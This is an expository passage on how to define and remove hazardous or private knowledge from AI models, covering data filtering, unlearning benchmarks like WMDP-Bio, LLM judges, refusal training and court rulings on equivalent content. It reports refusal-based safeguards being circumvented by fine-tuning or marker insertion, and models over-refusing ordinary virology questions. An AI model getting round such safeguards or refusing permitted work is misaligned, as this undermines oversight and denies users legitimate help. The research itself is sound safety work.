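People who label data for AI safety usually work from a written guideline, which is meant to remove this kind of variation. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) is a well-documented example. Its benchmark tests whether a model can unlearn the harmful uses of a subject and keep the harmless ones. In cybersecurity, for instance, the model should lose the ability to write a script that steals data but still explain how to protect data.

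They started from a public collection of harmful prompts with answers from an older model, GPT-3.5. The newer GPT-5 labelled each prompt with the general capability behind it, leaving out prompts for which it found no capability with both good and bad uses. Two graduate students, one in computer science and one in cybersecurity, then independently checked about 1,000 of the 6,732 labelled prompts. Under the guideline, they were to accept a label if the capability could plausibly serve both good and bad purposes, reject it if the capability was inherently harmful or too narrow, and otherwise mark it as unclear.

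The students' agreement came to a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kale and Harris give only the result, but invented counts show how such a figure can arise. Leave out the "unclear" option and suppose that annotators A and B judge 1,000 labels:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
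|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| A rejects | 40 | 260 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

They agree on 920 labels, or 92%. If each had accepted 70% at random, both would have accepted 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both would have rejected 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would have agreed on 58% by chance. So κ = (0.92 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.81. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

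People usually regard a kappa of 0.81 as high, but kappa depends on the mix of items. If A and B still agreed on 92% of the labels but each accepted 95% of them, agreement by chance would be 90.5% and kappa only 0.16. Two judges can also have a high kappa and still disagree often about hard cases. Suppose that 800 of the labels in the table are clear and that A and B agree on all of them. The 80 disagreements then all fall among the other 200, so A and B agree on only 60% of those. If each accepts half of these borderline labels, their kappa on them is 0.20.

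Kappa measures whether people apply a guideline in the same way, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the guideline puts the boundary in the right place. If the guideline for Ruiz's request were to remove every text that contains the word *epilepsy*, any two careful people would apply it identically, with a kappa of 1. They would remove the fact that epilepsy causes seizures and keep the sentence about her month on ward 6.

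In ConceptGuard, the guideline and the labelling prompt settled much of the boundary in advance. The prompt's example for GPT-5 labelled a request to bypass a firewall "computer networks", which is so broad that the harmless counterpart could be almost any question about networks. The students might have rejected the label "firewall evasion" as too narrow. Kale and Harris also revised the prompt after reviewing batches of 100 results, adding that a subject isn't dual-use if merely seeking information about it may serve a harmful aim. A toxicologist or a journalist might not have written this rule, though it is defensible.

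Later steps removed much of what people found hard to classify. The two students discussed their disagreements, and Kale and Harris discarded the labels that remained unclear. The students then merged narrow labels into broader ones. A merged group was kept only if both students had marked more than 90% of the same prompts for it, and groups with one or two prompts were dropped. This left 2,583 harmful prompts under 68 concepts, fewer than 40% of those GPT-5 had labelled. GPT-5 wrote a harmless counterpart for each prompt. The students checked about 387 of these pairs, with a kappa of 0.88.

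This is sensible for a benchmark, which needs clean labels, but it means the benchmark tests unlearning mostly on cases where the two students agreed. Even on those cases, the methods did poorly. Kale and Harris trained models on both the harmful and the harmless answers, used four methods to unlearn the harmful ones, and subtracted each model's average harmfulness score from its average helpfulness score. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best method, RMU, reached 0.31, compared with 0.62 for a model trained only on the harmless answers. Real requests would also include the unclear cases, which nobody could score without first deciding which answers were right.

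### Language models as judges

Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored the answers for harmfulness and helpfulness. Each tested model answered 5,166 questions, far more than two students could grade for every method. The same students graded 200 of the answers so that Kale and Harris could compare the students' judgement with GPT-5.4's.

At first the agreement was mediocre, with an average kappa of 0.44. The prompts for GPT-5.4 contained examples, and discussion with the students revealed that the model sometimes seemed to grade an answer by its resemblance to an example rather than by its quality. Kale and Harris replaced the examples with explicit criteria and tried again on a fresh sample of the same size, and kappa rose to 0.72.

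The change recalls the experiments on coins and shapes, where people's answers depended on whether they judged by a rule or by likeness. Here the rule worked better. Kale and Harris removed the examples and rewrote the criteria at the same time, so one can't tell how much each change contributed. They also had to sort the scores, which ran continuously from 0 to 1, into bins before computing kappa, and wider bins make agreement easier.

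A kappa of 0.72 means that GPT-5.4 largely agreed with two particular students. If both students had missed the same thing, a judge that matched them more closely would have missed it too. The written criteria also require a low harmfulness score for an incomprehensible answer, so a model that produces gibberish counts as safe on that scale and is penalised only on the helpfulness scale. GPT-5.4 belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the harmless answers, and Kale and Harris warn that it may favour similar text.

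Judging sameness is harder than judging harm because the judge has to decide whether an answer gives away the target, either alone or combined with the model's earlier answers. Agreement on harmfulness doesn't show how well GPT-5.4 would judge sameness. Wei and colleagues' test for facts that a reader can still infer relies on this kind of judgment. A developer who uses a judge of sameness for Ruiz's request should compare its decisions with people's on ward facts and weak clues, since almost any judge will pass a test made of paraphrases.

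Language models can also help correct human labels. Zhang and colleagues used them to help revise the sentence-similarity ratings, but people still had to decide what the ambiguous conditions meant.

### Reasons and appeals

A developer might prefer an embedding because it is more consistent than human judges, but that consistency is of little use if the score ranks Tom Hale's treatment above the ward facts. A person who reads both ward facts can see what they reveal together. A person can also consider things that no rule mentioned, such as the hospital listing its wards on its website or Ruiz having spoken publicly about her illness.

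People can also explain their decisions. In the tree study, the maintenance workers seemed bad at reasoning about diseases when judged by their choices alone, but their explanations showed that they were drawing on knowledge of how diseases spread. Similarly, if two reviewers disagree about the donation, an auditor can't tell whether they use different criteria or different thresholds until they explain their reasoning.

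A stated reason also gives Ruiz something to contest. If a reviewer keeps the fact about her stay because "it doesn't mention an illness", she can reply that ward 6 treats only one illness, whereas a cosine of 0.33 would be hard to dispute. People sometimes give reasons that played no part in their decision, but others can still check whether the reviewer applies the same reason to the next case.

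The main drawback of human judges is that they can review only a small share of the data. In ConceptGuard, people checked about 15% of GPT-5's labels for a few thousand prompts, and a training corpus has billions of documents. So people usually write the instructions, label a sample and check some of the results, while a program extends their decisions to everything else. They can weigh context only in the cases they see, though where users can appeal, more cases reach a person.

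### Guidelines, panels and published disagreement

A written guideline is the best remedy when reviewers disagree about which features to compare. For example, it can require them to remove anything that lets a reader infer a diagnosis, whether or not it comes from a medical record. A guideline works less well when reviewers disagree about thresholds. ConceptGuard's annotators had to decide whether a use was "plausible" and whether a concept was "too narrow", and the guideline gave no measure of either. Worked examples of borderline cases would help human annotators, even though examples seem to have misled GPT-5.4. A guideline's author makes its decisions for all the reviewers, so the author's reasons should be public too.

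Using a panel of reviewers reduces the effect of random mistakes. If each reviewer has an 80% chance of applying a guideline correctly to a hard case, and their errors are independent, the majority of a panel of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. This calculation assumes that there is a correct answer, which the guideline has to supply.

When reviewers use different criteria, a vote measures which view is more common in the pool they are drawn from. Suppose that 60% of the available reviewers would remove the donation because it hints at Ruiz's illness, and 40% would keep it because it isn't medical data. A panel of three drawn at random would remove it 65% of the time, so the result would depend heavily on who was on the panel. A panel of 101 would remove it about 98% of the time, but this far greater predictability only reflects a better estimate of the pool's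 majority view. A panel drawn from a different pool, such as one made up of reporters, could just as predictably keep the donation.

Some cases remain unclear even after a good guideline and a fair discussion. For those, a developer can publish the share of reviewers who counted each item as the same knowledge instead of a single verdict, perhaps ten out of ten for the paraphrase, six for the stay on ward 6 and none for the novelist. The record should include the answers reviewers gave before any discussion, with their reasons, because a split of six to four could mean that they used two different criteria or that they applied the same criterion to a doubtful case. Giving reviewers some items again after a month would show how much of the split comes from reviewers being inconsistent with themselves, which a kappa between two people on one occasion can't show.

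An evaluator could then report how well an unlearning method does on the items that everyone included, and separately on the disputed ones. This is more informative than dropping the disputed items, because a method is most likely to remove too much or too little of those by somebody's standard. The share of reviewers who include an item is now the measure *s* in the formula for scope, but the developer still has to set *θ* and decide whether six out of ten is enough to remove the fact that Ruiz spent March 2019 on ward 6.

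## Sameness decided by what the knowledge lets someone do

Developers who want to keep a model from helping with weapons care more about what someone could do with a fact than about the fact itself. They can use a task-based standard, under which two items count as the same knowledge if they contribute to the same capability. For example, a locksmith's manual, a map of back lanes and a family's holiday dates cover different subjects, but they would count as the same under this standard because all three would help a burglar.

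An item's contribution is the amount by which it raises a person's chance of success. If *B* is everything the person already has, the contribution of an item *x* is

*c*(*x*) = *P*(success with *B* and *x*) − *P*(success with *B*)

In the formula for scope, *c* replaces the similarity measure *s*, so an item falls within the scope if *c*(*x*) is at least *θ*, whatever its wording or subject. If the task is to find out Ana Ruiz's diagnosis, the ward facts together contribute a lot and Tom Hale's treatment contributes nothing. This is the reverse of their order when ranked by shared words.

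### What to carry out of a burning house

In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied groups of things that people put together to reach a goal, such as the things to take from one's home during a fire, which might include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. Ordinary categories follow correlations in the world. An animal with feathers probably also flies and builds nests, so birds resemble one another in many ways. The things to save from a fire don't resemble one another like this, and a dog has far more in common with a wolf than with a stereo. Barsalou defined an ad hoc category as one that cuts across these correlations and most people don't usually think of.

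In the first experiment, people read a short description of a situation, the name of a category and six items. The categories included "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" and "things that could fall on your head". People picked out the items that belonged, then ranked all six by how good a member each was. Ad hoc categories turned out to have better and worse members, as clearly as categories like fruit do. But the links in memory between ad hoc categories and their members are much weaker, in both directions. A blanket will make most people think of beds before they think of fires. Likewise, a reviewer who reads a document without the task in mind may not notice that it would help.

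Barsalou's *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985) compared possible reasons why people judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. In ordinary categories, people preferred members that resembled the rest of the category. Resemblance didn't predict their judgments in categories built around a goal. Those judgments depended on how often people had encountered the item as a member of the category and how close it came to an ideal set by the goal. For clothes to wear in the snow, the ideal is presumably warmth, and a garment needn't look like the others to be warm.

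A filter built from examples can make errors about what a text would let an attacker do. If a program averages the embeddings of known hazardous texts and looks for others nearby, it measures resemblance to those texts. It can therefore flag a text that adds nothing to what an attacker knows and miss one that supplies a missing step.

### Is hazardous knowledge such a category?

Researchers who study the removal of hazardous knowledge often use a test called WMDP-Bio (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Subject-matter experts wrote its 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) lists the test's six topics, including virology, bioterrorism and research on using viruses to carry genes. Doctors use these viruses in gene therapy, so a paper on them may have more in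 common with a paper on treating an inherited disease than with one on bioterrorism. The test includes the topic because someone could also use the knowledge to create a biological threat.

Models also represent hazardous and harmless questions in similar ways. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, mapped a model's internal activity in two dimensions as it processed questions from WMDP-Bio and from an ordinary virology exam. The region that held 90% of the WMDP-Bio questions also held 43% of the exam questions.

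There are two reasons to doubt that hazardous knowledge is fully an ad hoc category. First, biosecurity specialists think about it every day, and Barsalou expected frequent use to make an ad hoc category as familiar as an ordinary one. Trained people can also agree on its members, as the two students who checked ConceptGuard's dual-use labels mostly did. Second, hazardous biology seems to have its own vocabulary, which a category that cut across all correlations would lack. O'Brien and colleagues compiled a list of keywords that caught 98% of the papers WMDP labelled as hazardous.

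The same list was much worse at leaving harmless texts alone. Only 44% to 58% of what it caught was hazardous, depending on the test set. Its success at catching hazardous texts is also partly a result of the labels, which came from papers on WMDP's six topics. The sample never included texts that would help an attacker in some other way, so the test could not show whether the list would miss them. Hazardous knowledge seems to have a core that people and programs can recognise by subject, and other parts that belong with it only because they serve the same goal. A filter built from examples can find the core, but nobody has measured how much hazardous knowledge lies outside it.

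### From a weapon to a web page

O'Brien and colleagues published enough detail to trace one filter from its aim to the removal of a single document. They wanted models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons but keep all other knowledge. They acknowledge that a real system needs a careful boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, but say they took the score on WMDP-Bio as their target instead of confronting this problem.

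WMDP comes with 24,453 scientific papers to forget, including those its questions are based on, and 66,360 papers on general biology to retain. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract specialised terms from the 15,231 forget papers in their training sample, then judge whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if hazardous papers made up at least 40% of the labelled papers that contained it. This left 6,178 terms, including "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", which barely suggest danger on their own.

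The strong filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in a short final stage on selected text it removed flagged documents only if a small classifier also rejected them.

The classifier was trained on the labelled papers, on a language model's rewrites of them as lectures, articles and exams, and on web pages labelled by Llama. Llama was prompted to label borderline texts as hazardous and to favour that label for technical texts about COVID. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, so an estimated probability of about 1% was enough to remove a document.

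| Step | Result | Who or what made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful capability | Biological weapons | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Test of the capability | 1,273 questions on six topics | The experts who wrote WMDP-Bio |
| Example texts | 24,453 papers to forget and 66,360 to retain | The makers of WMDP, partly with a keyword list they did not publish |
| Keywords | 6,178 terms | Llama, then a 40% cutoff tuned on labelled papers |
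| Strong filter | Remove any document with two terms | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Classifier's labels | Hazardous or not | The makers of WMDP for papers, Llama for web pages |
| Classifier's threshold | 0.0105 | O'Brien and colleagues |

Nobody in this chain estimated how much any document would help someone make a weapon. The experts came closest when they wrote the questions, and every later step compared texts with other texts. Some results look odd given the original aim, such as the weak filter's removal of a news report on oil prices during the pandemic and the Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short.

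Even so, the filter did what O'Brien and colleagues wanted. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on WMDP-Bio in two ways. The first version showed the model all four options and left out 405 questions because three other models had picked the right answers without being shown the questions. On the full test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The second version never showed the options together, and a program checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

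| Training data | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, hardly suffered, but only four of the test's 57 subjects are close to biology, so the average could hide some damage there. The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it, whereas unlearned models often recover after a few hundred steps.

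The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied to them. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of forget papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this, but no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied text.

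The filtered model has lost the target knowledge by a standard of shared facts, but by the task-based standard, whether it has depends on what the user can give it. A model that can search the web may regain much of the capability, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user with the same search tool could find the text without the model, which would limit how much the model adds.

### When most of what a filter removes is harmless

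The classifier also gives a rough idea of how many harmless documents the strong filter removed. At a threshold of 0.5, the keyword filter and classifier together removed 0.94% of the documents in the main training stage, while keywords alone removed 8.42%. The classifier therefore rated only about one in nine of the documents with two keywords as more likely than not to be hazardous.

Even with a far more accurate filter, most of the documents removed would be harmless, because hazardous ones are rare. Suppose 0.1% of 100 million documents are hazardous, and a filter catches 99% of these (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false-positive rate).

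| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 99,000 | 999,000 | 1,098,000 |
| Kept | 1,000 | 98,901,000 | 98,902,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 99,900,000 | 100,000,000 |

The filter's precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous, is 99,000 / 1,098,000, or about 9%. To reach 50%, it would have to flag only one harmless document in a thousand.

Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on a training corpus. In O'Brien and colleagues' test set, more than a third of the documents were hazardous, which raises precision, but the harmless ones included web pages that the keywords had already flagged, which lowers it. The researchers did not measure precision on the training data because labelling enough of it would have been too hard.

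Although the filter in the example has a precision of only 9%, it removes just 1% of the harmless text. A developer could easily accept that loss if the mistakes fell at random, but they tend to fall on neighbouring subjects. If the corpus has 2 million harmless documents about biology, and 900,000 of the 999,000 mistakes are among them, the filter removes 45% of the harmless biology documents while removing only 1% of harmless text overall.

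Adding a classifier as a second check helps. Suppose it reviews the 1,098,000 flagged documents, confirms 95% of the hazardous ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones. The developer then removes 94,050 hazardous documents and 99,900 harmless ones, so precision rises to 48%. But 5,950 hazardous documents now stay in the training data instead of 1,000. Whether the higher precision justifies this depends on how much the additional 4,950 documents would help someone, which error counts don't measure.

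### Medicine without biology

When Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine, they started by defining it as information that could be useful in a clinical context. But they based most of the boundary on exam topics, so it leaves out psychiatry and pregnancy, which clinics deal with every day.

The definition also has to separate medicine from biology, which the models were meant to keep. Medical genetics counts as medicine, for example, while non-medical genetics and biochemistry don't. A paragraph about a gene could count as either, depending on whether it mentions a disease. The separation was also imperfect in the results, where filtering by token slightly reduced the models' scores in biology but not in subjects less related to medicine.

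To set the threshold of their classifier, Rathi and Radford picked the value with the highest F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

They chose F1 as a fair balance between the two kinds of error, which it is for an experiment on medicine, but it could be a bad choice for weapons. Suppose one threshold gives a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8, and another gives 0.6 and 0.98. The F1 scores are 0.85 and 0.74, so choosing the higher score selects the first threshold, which misses ten times as much hazardous text (20% instead of 2%). A developer who thinks one missed text does more harm than many wrongly removed ones should give recall more weight, and must then decide how much more.

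In Rathi and Radford's largest models, filtering individual tokens slowed the learning of medical text more than 7,000-fold, while filtering whole documents slowed it only about 30-fold. This is probably because medical text is scattered across documents. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40% or so contained a little medical text, and a document filter can only keep or discard each of them whole.

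The document classifier was more accurate at classifying documents than the token classifier was at classifying tokens, with an F1 of 0.94 against 0.89, but its higher score did not mean a larger effect on what the model learned. The slowdown measures how well a model predicts medical text, which is closer to the capability than a label is but still isn't the ability to treat a patient.

Text can also teach a skill without being about it. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2, which its developers had meant to train on English, picked up some basic French from scraps quoted in English web pages. A filter for pages about France would have missed most of those scraps. For future work, Rathi and Radford suggest a more direct method that estimates how much each piece of text influences a capability and filters by that.

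Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, argue that even such refinements only estimate what a model will learn from the remaining text. While a model trained on filtered text, they also regularly applied gradient ascent to some of the medical documents they had removed. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, a model trained with whole documents removed needed 0.10 million tokens, one trained with token filtering needed 0.23 million, and one trained with filtering and gradient ascent needed 2.09 million. The last figure is about 20 times the first, but someone with the model's parameters could easily collect 2 million tokens of medical text.

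### Five levels of data

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) worry that models trained on biological data might one day help someone design a dangerous virus. They propose sorting such data from the start into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what it could reasonably be expected to teach a model. Access becomes stricter as the level rises.

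| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits that matter for pandemics in animals | For people with a verified identity |
| 3 | Traits that make viruses dangerous to humans | For approved uses |
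| 4 | Traits of variants more dangerous than the known natural ones | After screening in advance |

There is some evidence that the type of data matters. When the developers of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 left out viral data, the models did worse on tasks about viruses. Later training on such data made Evo 2 better at some of them. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels assume data mainly supports capabilities closely related to its content. They expect data on what viruses do to matter more than genetic sequences, yet several models already make useful predictions from sequences alone. If models can generalise that far, the levels will need revision, so they call the scheme a set of hypotheses to test.

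Applying the levels also moves the standard back towards subject matter. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American rules for depending on what scientists "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, because the phrase is too vague to apply consistently. Their own definitions use it too, and they want a board of experts to replace it with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. A laboratory could apply such lists easily, but they would describe what the data is about, and only the board's reasons for drawing them up would connect them to a capability.

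The best-known objection to restricting such data comes from the response to COVID-19. Researchers published the new virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine developers began working from it within days. The proposed levels would normally restrict data on a virus of this kind. Bloomfield and colleagues accept the point and recommend lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because sharing data in real time can greatly benefit public health.

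That exemption answers the objection only for data about the outbreak itself. Scientists who face a new virus also rely on research done on related viruses in earlier years, when no exemption applied. And once data has been open for a year, restoring the restriction won't remove the copies people have already made. The exemption is still reasonable, but it means the levels don't depend only on contribution to harm, because an outbreak changes the benefit of sharing the data without changing what a model could learn from it.

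### Marking instead of removing

A developer can also leave hazardous knowledge in a model and restrict its use. Lee and colleagues call their version of this Token Inoculation. They first train a model further on WMDP's forget papers, with a special marker in front of each hazardous sentence. Then they train it on pairs of examples with the same question, where one example has the marker just before a hazardous answer and the other has a refusal with no marker. The marker never appears in ordinary use, so the model refuses such questions.

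The results are better than one might expect from a method that teaches a model hazardous answers. The table shows multiple-choice scores for Qwen2.5-14B, where a refusal counts as a wrong answer:

| Method | WMDP-Bio | Average of biology, virology and non-science subjects in MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Training to refuse, without marked answers | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
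| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

When the models had to write out their answers, the one with Token Inoculation refused 88% of the WMDP-Bio questions, but also 30% of the virology exam questions. The model with plain refusal training refused 95% and 48%, respectively. The RMU model rarely refused and mostly gave wrong answers, yet language-model judges found usable hazardous detail in 14% of its replies, compared with 7% for Token Inoculation and 45% for the original model.

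Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it retains knowledge of the subject it is refusing. Across 24 training runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge behind the marker tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Rathi and Radford found a corresponding weakness in filtered models. These models could learn to refuse medical questions because they could tell medicine from other subjects, but small ones had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would find it hard to make them allow one and refuse the other.

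Marking still requires deciding which sentences to mark, and Lee and colleagues used embeddings to do this. They took two groups of sentences that contained certain keywords, one about manipulating organisms and one about clinical matters, and computed the direction from the average of one group to the average of the other. They marked a sentence if the cosine between its embedding and this direction was above 0.15. 40.5% of the forget papers met this threshold. In Barsalou's experiments on goals, resemblance to an average failed to predict membership. But a mistake does less harm here than in a filter, because a wrongly marked sentence stays in the model.

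The method works only if the provider keeps control of the model, because anyone who has the parameters can put the marker in front of the answer or train the refusals away. Users who typed the marker into their questions gained nothing, and the refusal rate rose slightly. For a model on the provider's own servers, restricting by use fits dual-use knowledge well, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, and the provider could insert the marker for users it has approved. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for filtered models, where only trusted users could access a database of the missing knowledge.

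### The same manual in different hands

All these methods need some estimate of how much a piece of knowledge contributes, and that depends on who has it. For example, a certain manual might help one person repair a mechanical watch more than it would help another.

| Reader | Chance without the manual | Chance with it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner without tools | 0% | 1% | 1 point |
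| Hobbyist with tools | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| The same hobbyist, who already owns a similar manual | 60% | 61% | 1 point |
| Watchmaker | 95% | 96% | 1 point |

With a threshold of 10 points, the same manual is within the scope for one reader out of four. A developer who tests the two similar manuals one at a time finds that removing either lowers the hobbyist's score by one point, and may conclude that both are harmless. Removing both lowers it by 41 points. The ward facts in the Ruiz case have the opposite pattern, since they matter only together, so testing documents one at a time can go wrong in both directions.

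*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says that how much a biological AI system matters for security depends partly on the user's expertise, access to the model and means of physically carrying out its suggestions. It rates protein design as a moderate risk but says the level depends on context, with more reason for concern when the user can also get molecules made. The review presents its ratings as an aid to coordination, not as a validated score.

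The most direct way to measure how much a model contributes to a task is an uplift study, which compares how well people perform the task with and without the model's help. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, contrasts uplift studies with tests of knowledge and describes a gap between models' theoretical knowledge and what people achieve in a laboratory. It also finds signs that AI gives some help.

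WMDP-Bio is on the paper side of that gap. O'Brien and colleagues say that it tests knowledge of facts related to biological risk, and that the risk itself may require other abilities, such as using tools. One of their failed experiments shows that scores can also be a poor guide to knowledge. They trained filtered models on documents that another model had rewritten to contain false biology, hoping to make the filtered models know even less. Scores on WMDP-Bio often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

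An uplift study avoids that mistake because it tests what people can do. But it measures a whole model with a particular group of users, and nobody could repeat it for each of 410 million documents. If it shows that a filtered model still helps beginners, the developer learns that the filter missed something, but not which of the remaining documents to remove.

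## Who has the authority to set the boundary

Someone has to decide how many harmless documents a filter may remove to catch one hazardous one, and whether six reviewers out of ten are enough to remove Ruiz's stay on ward 6. By default, the developer decides or leaves the decision to whichever model labels the data. The person who makes a request, a body of experts, a court or regulator, or the people who use the model could decide instead.

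Those who might set the boundary know different things, and a badly drawn one harms them to different degrees. The table lists what we might therefore expect of each, though individual developers and judges will differ.

| Who decides | What they know best | Likely error | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who makes the request | Which facts would expose them | Too wide, because other people bear the loss, but with gaps where they didn't think of a route | None, unless someone reviews the request |
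| The developer | What the model can produce and what a removal damages | Whichever error costs the company less | Often only to the developer, unless the law provides more |
| An expert body | What the knowledge lets someone do | The habits of one profession, and too wide if people blame it for disasters but not for lost research | Depends on its rules |
| A court or regulator | The law and the arguments of both sides | Too narrow, because it mostly sees the items that someone brings to it | Usually to a higher court |
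| The affected public | What people use the knowledge for | Too narrow, if many people are curious about one person's secret | Only through politics or a new consultation |

People tend to complain when a removal fails, not when it takes out too much. If a model still reveals Ruiz's diagnosis, she can find out and object. A patient who asks what ward 6 treats and gets "I don't know" will probably assume the model never contained the information. A developer who hears only about failed removals will tend to remove more, and fines for failed removals would have the same effect. So it matters who can challenge a decision as well as who makes it.

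### A court order that reaches paraphrases

European courts have already had to decide, in disputes about social media, when two statements are the same for the purpose of removal. In April 2016 a Facebook user shared a news article about the Austrian Greens with a photograph of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, the party's leader in parliament, and added an insulting comment. She asked Facebook to delete the comment, but the company left it up. That December a court in Vienna ordered Facebook to stop spreading pictures of her with the same claims, whether word for word or in equivalent terms. An appeal court limited the ban on equivalent wording to posts that someone had brought to Facebook's attention.

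Austria's Supreme Court then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether such orders were lawful. It asked because an EU law, the e-Commerce Directive, forbade countries to make hosts monitor everything they store. The Court of Justice answered in *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) that a national court may order a host to remove equivalent content as well as identical copies. The judges reasoned that a defamatory statement is illegal because of its message, not its particular words. If an order covered only the exact words, people could evade it with small changes, and the victim would have to keep going back to court.

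The judges ruled that an order can cover a reworded post only if the message remains "essentially unchanged" and the post contains specific elements that the order names, such as the person's name and the circumstances of the original infringement. Any differences in wording must also be small enough that the host doesn't have to make "an independent assessment". The judges expected hosts to find such posts with automated search tools. They added that EU law doesn't prevent an order from applying worldwide, within the limits of international law.

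The national court chooses the target *t* and the respects *r* in the formula for scope, and the host supplies the measure *s* and does the search. This division of work is sensible because the court hears arguments about what is illegal, and the host has the software and the posts. It also means the host does not have to act as a judge.

The judgment, however, leaves the threshold *θ* open. An engineer can't tell from "essentially unchanged" what score a post must reach. The list of elements also includes "equivalent content to that which was declared to be illegal", which is what the list was meant to define. A program can look for a name, but it needs a further standard to recognise equivalence. *Facebook can be compelled to track illegal content worldwide* (Chochon, 2019) reports that Facebook and digital rights activists criticised equivalence as "a vague concept" that could severely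 restrict free expression, while others welcomed the judgment because it doesn't require hosts to monitor everything.

Suppose a court made a similar order for Ruiz and named two elements, Councillor Ana Ruiz and treatment for epilepsy. The paraphrase contains both, so the order covers it. Her election, Tom Hale's treatment, the general fact about seizures and the novelist each lack at least one, so they remain. A host could sort all of these correctly without an embedding. The two ward facts would also remain, because neither contains both elements and a host could connect them only by making its own assessment. If Ruiz pointed out the stay on ward 6, the court could add it to the order, but if that order were published, readers would know where to look.

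The judgment offers an example for removing knowledge from AI systems but does not directly govern them. It concerns companies that store what their users post, whereas a language model composes its own replies.

### A false quotation in many versions

A German case tests whether a host can match altered content without assessing it. Since at least 2015, Facebook users have spread a picture of the Green politician Renate Künast with words she never said: "Integration starts with you, as a German, learning Turkish". Bernhard and Nicolaus (2026) explain in *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* that the sentence seems to be a distortion of something she said on television in 2010. The writer Thilo Sarrazin had called another guest, the politician Aygül Özkan, by the wrong surname, and Künast told him that integration begins with him, as a German, remembering Özkan's name.

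Meta, Facebook's owner, deleted the copies that Künast reported. Other copies stayed up at different addresses, and users kept uploading altered versions. Schebitz (2026), in *BGH verhandelt Haftung von Facebook für Falschzitate*, describes reporting each one as a laborious race, since removed content often comes back slightly changed. Künast sued in April 2021 to make Meta find the rest itself.

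A year later the Frankfurt Regional Court ruled that Meta had to find and delete every version of the meme, without waiting for Künast to send each address. It also awarded her €10,000 for the violation of her personality rights, which protect a person's reputation and public image. In January 2024 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt upheld most of the ruling but not the payment. Both sides appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

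The Frankfurt order covered content "identical and similar in essence" to the meme, as Etteldorf (2025) reports in *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks' liability for memes*. Facebook objected that this was too vague and technically impossible to carry out, and that such broad filtering could remove lawful posts. In February 2025 the Federal Court of Justice suspended the case to wait for an EU judgment in *Russmedia*, a dispute about an online marketplace. It resumed on 27 October 2026, then suspended the case again and referred questions on six points to the EU court. The news agency AFP (2026), in *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook*, reports that they include the following:

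- whether the operator of a social network that publishes posts without editorial control is fully responsible for them under data protection law;
- whether such an operator can rely on the liability exemptions in the e-Commerce Directive;
- which criteria determine whether such a network counts as a hosting service;
- whether the operator must check content similar to an illegal post only automatically, or also individually and by hand.

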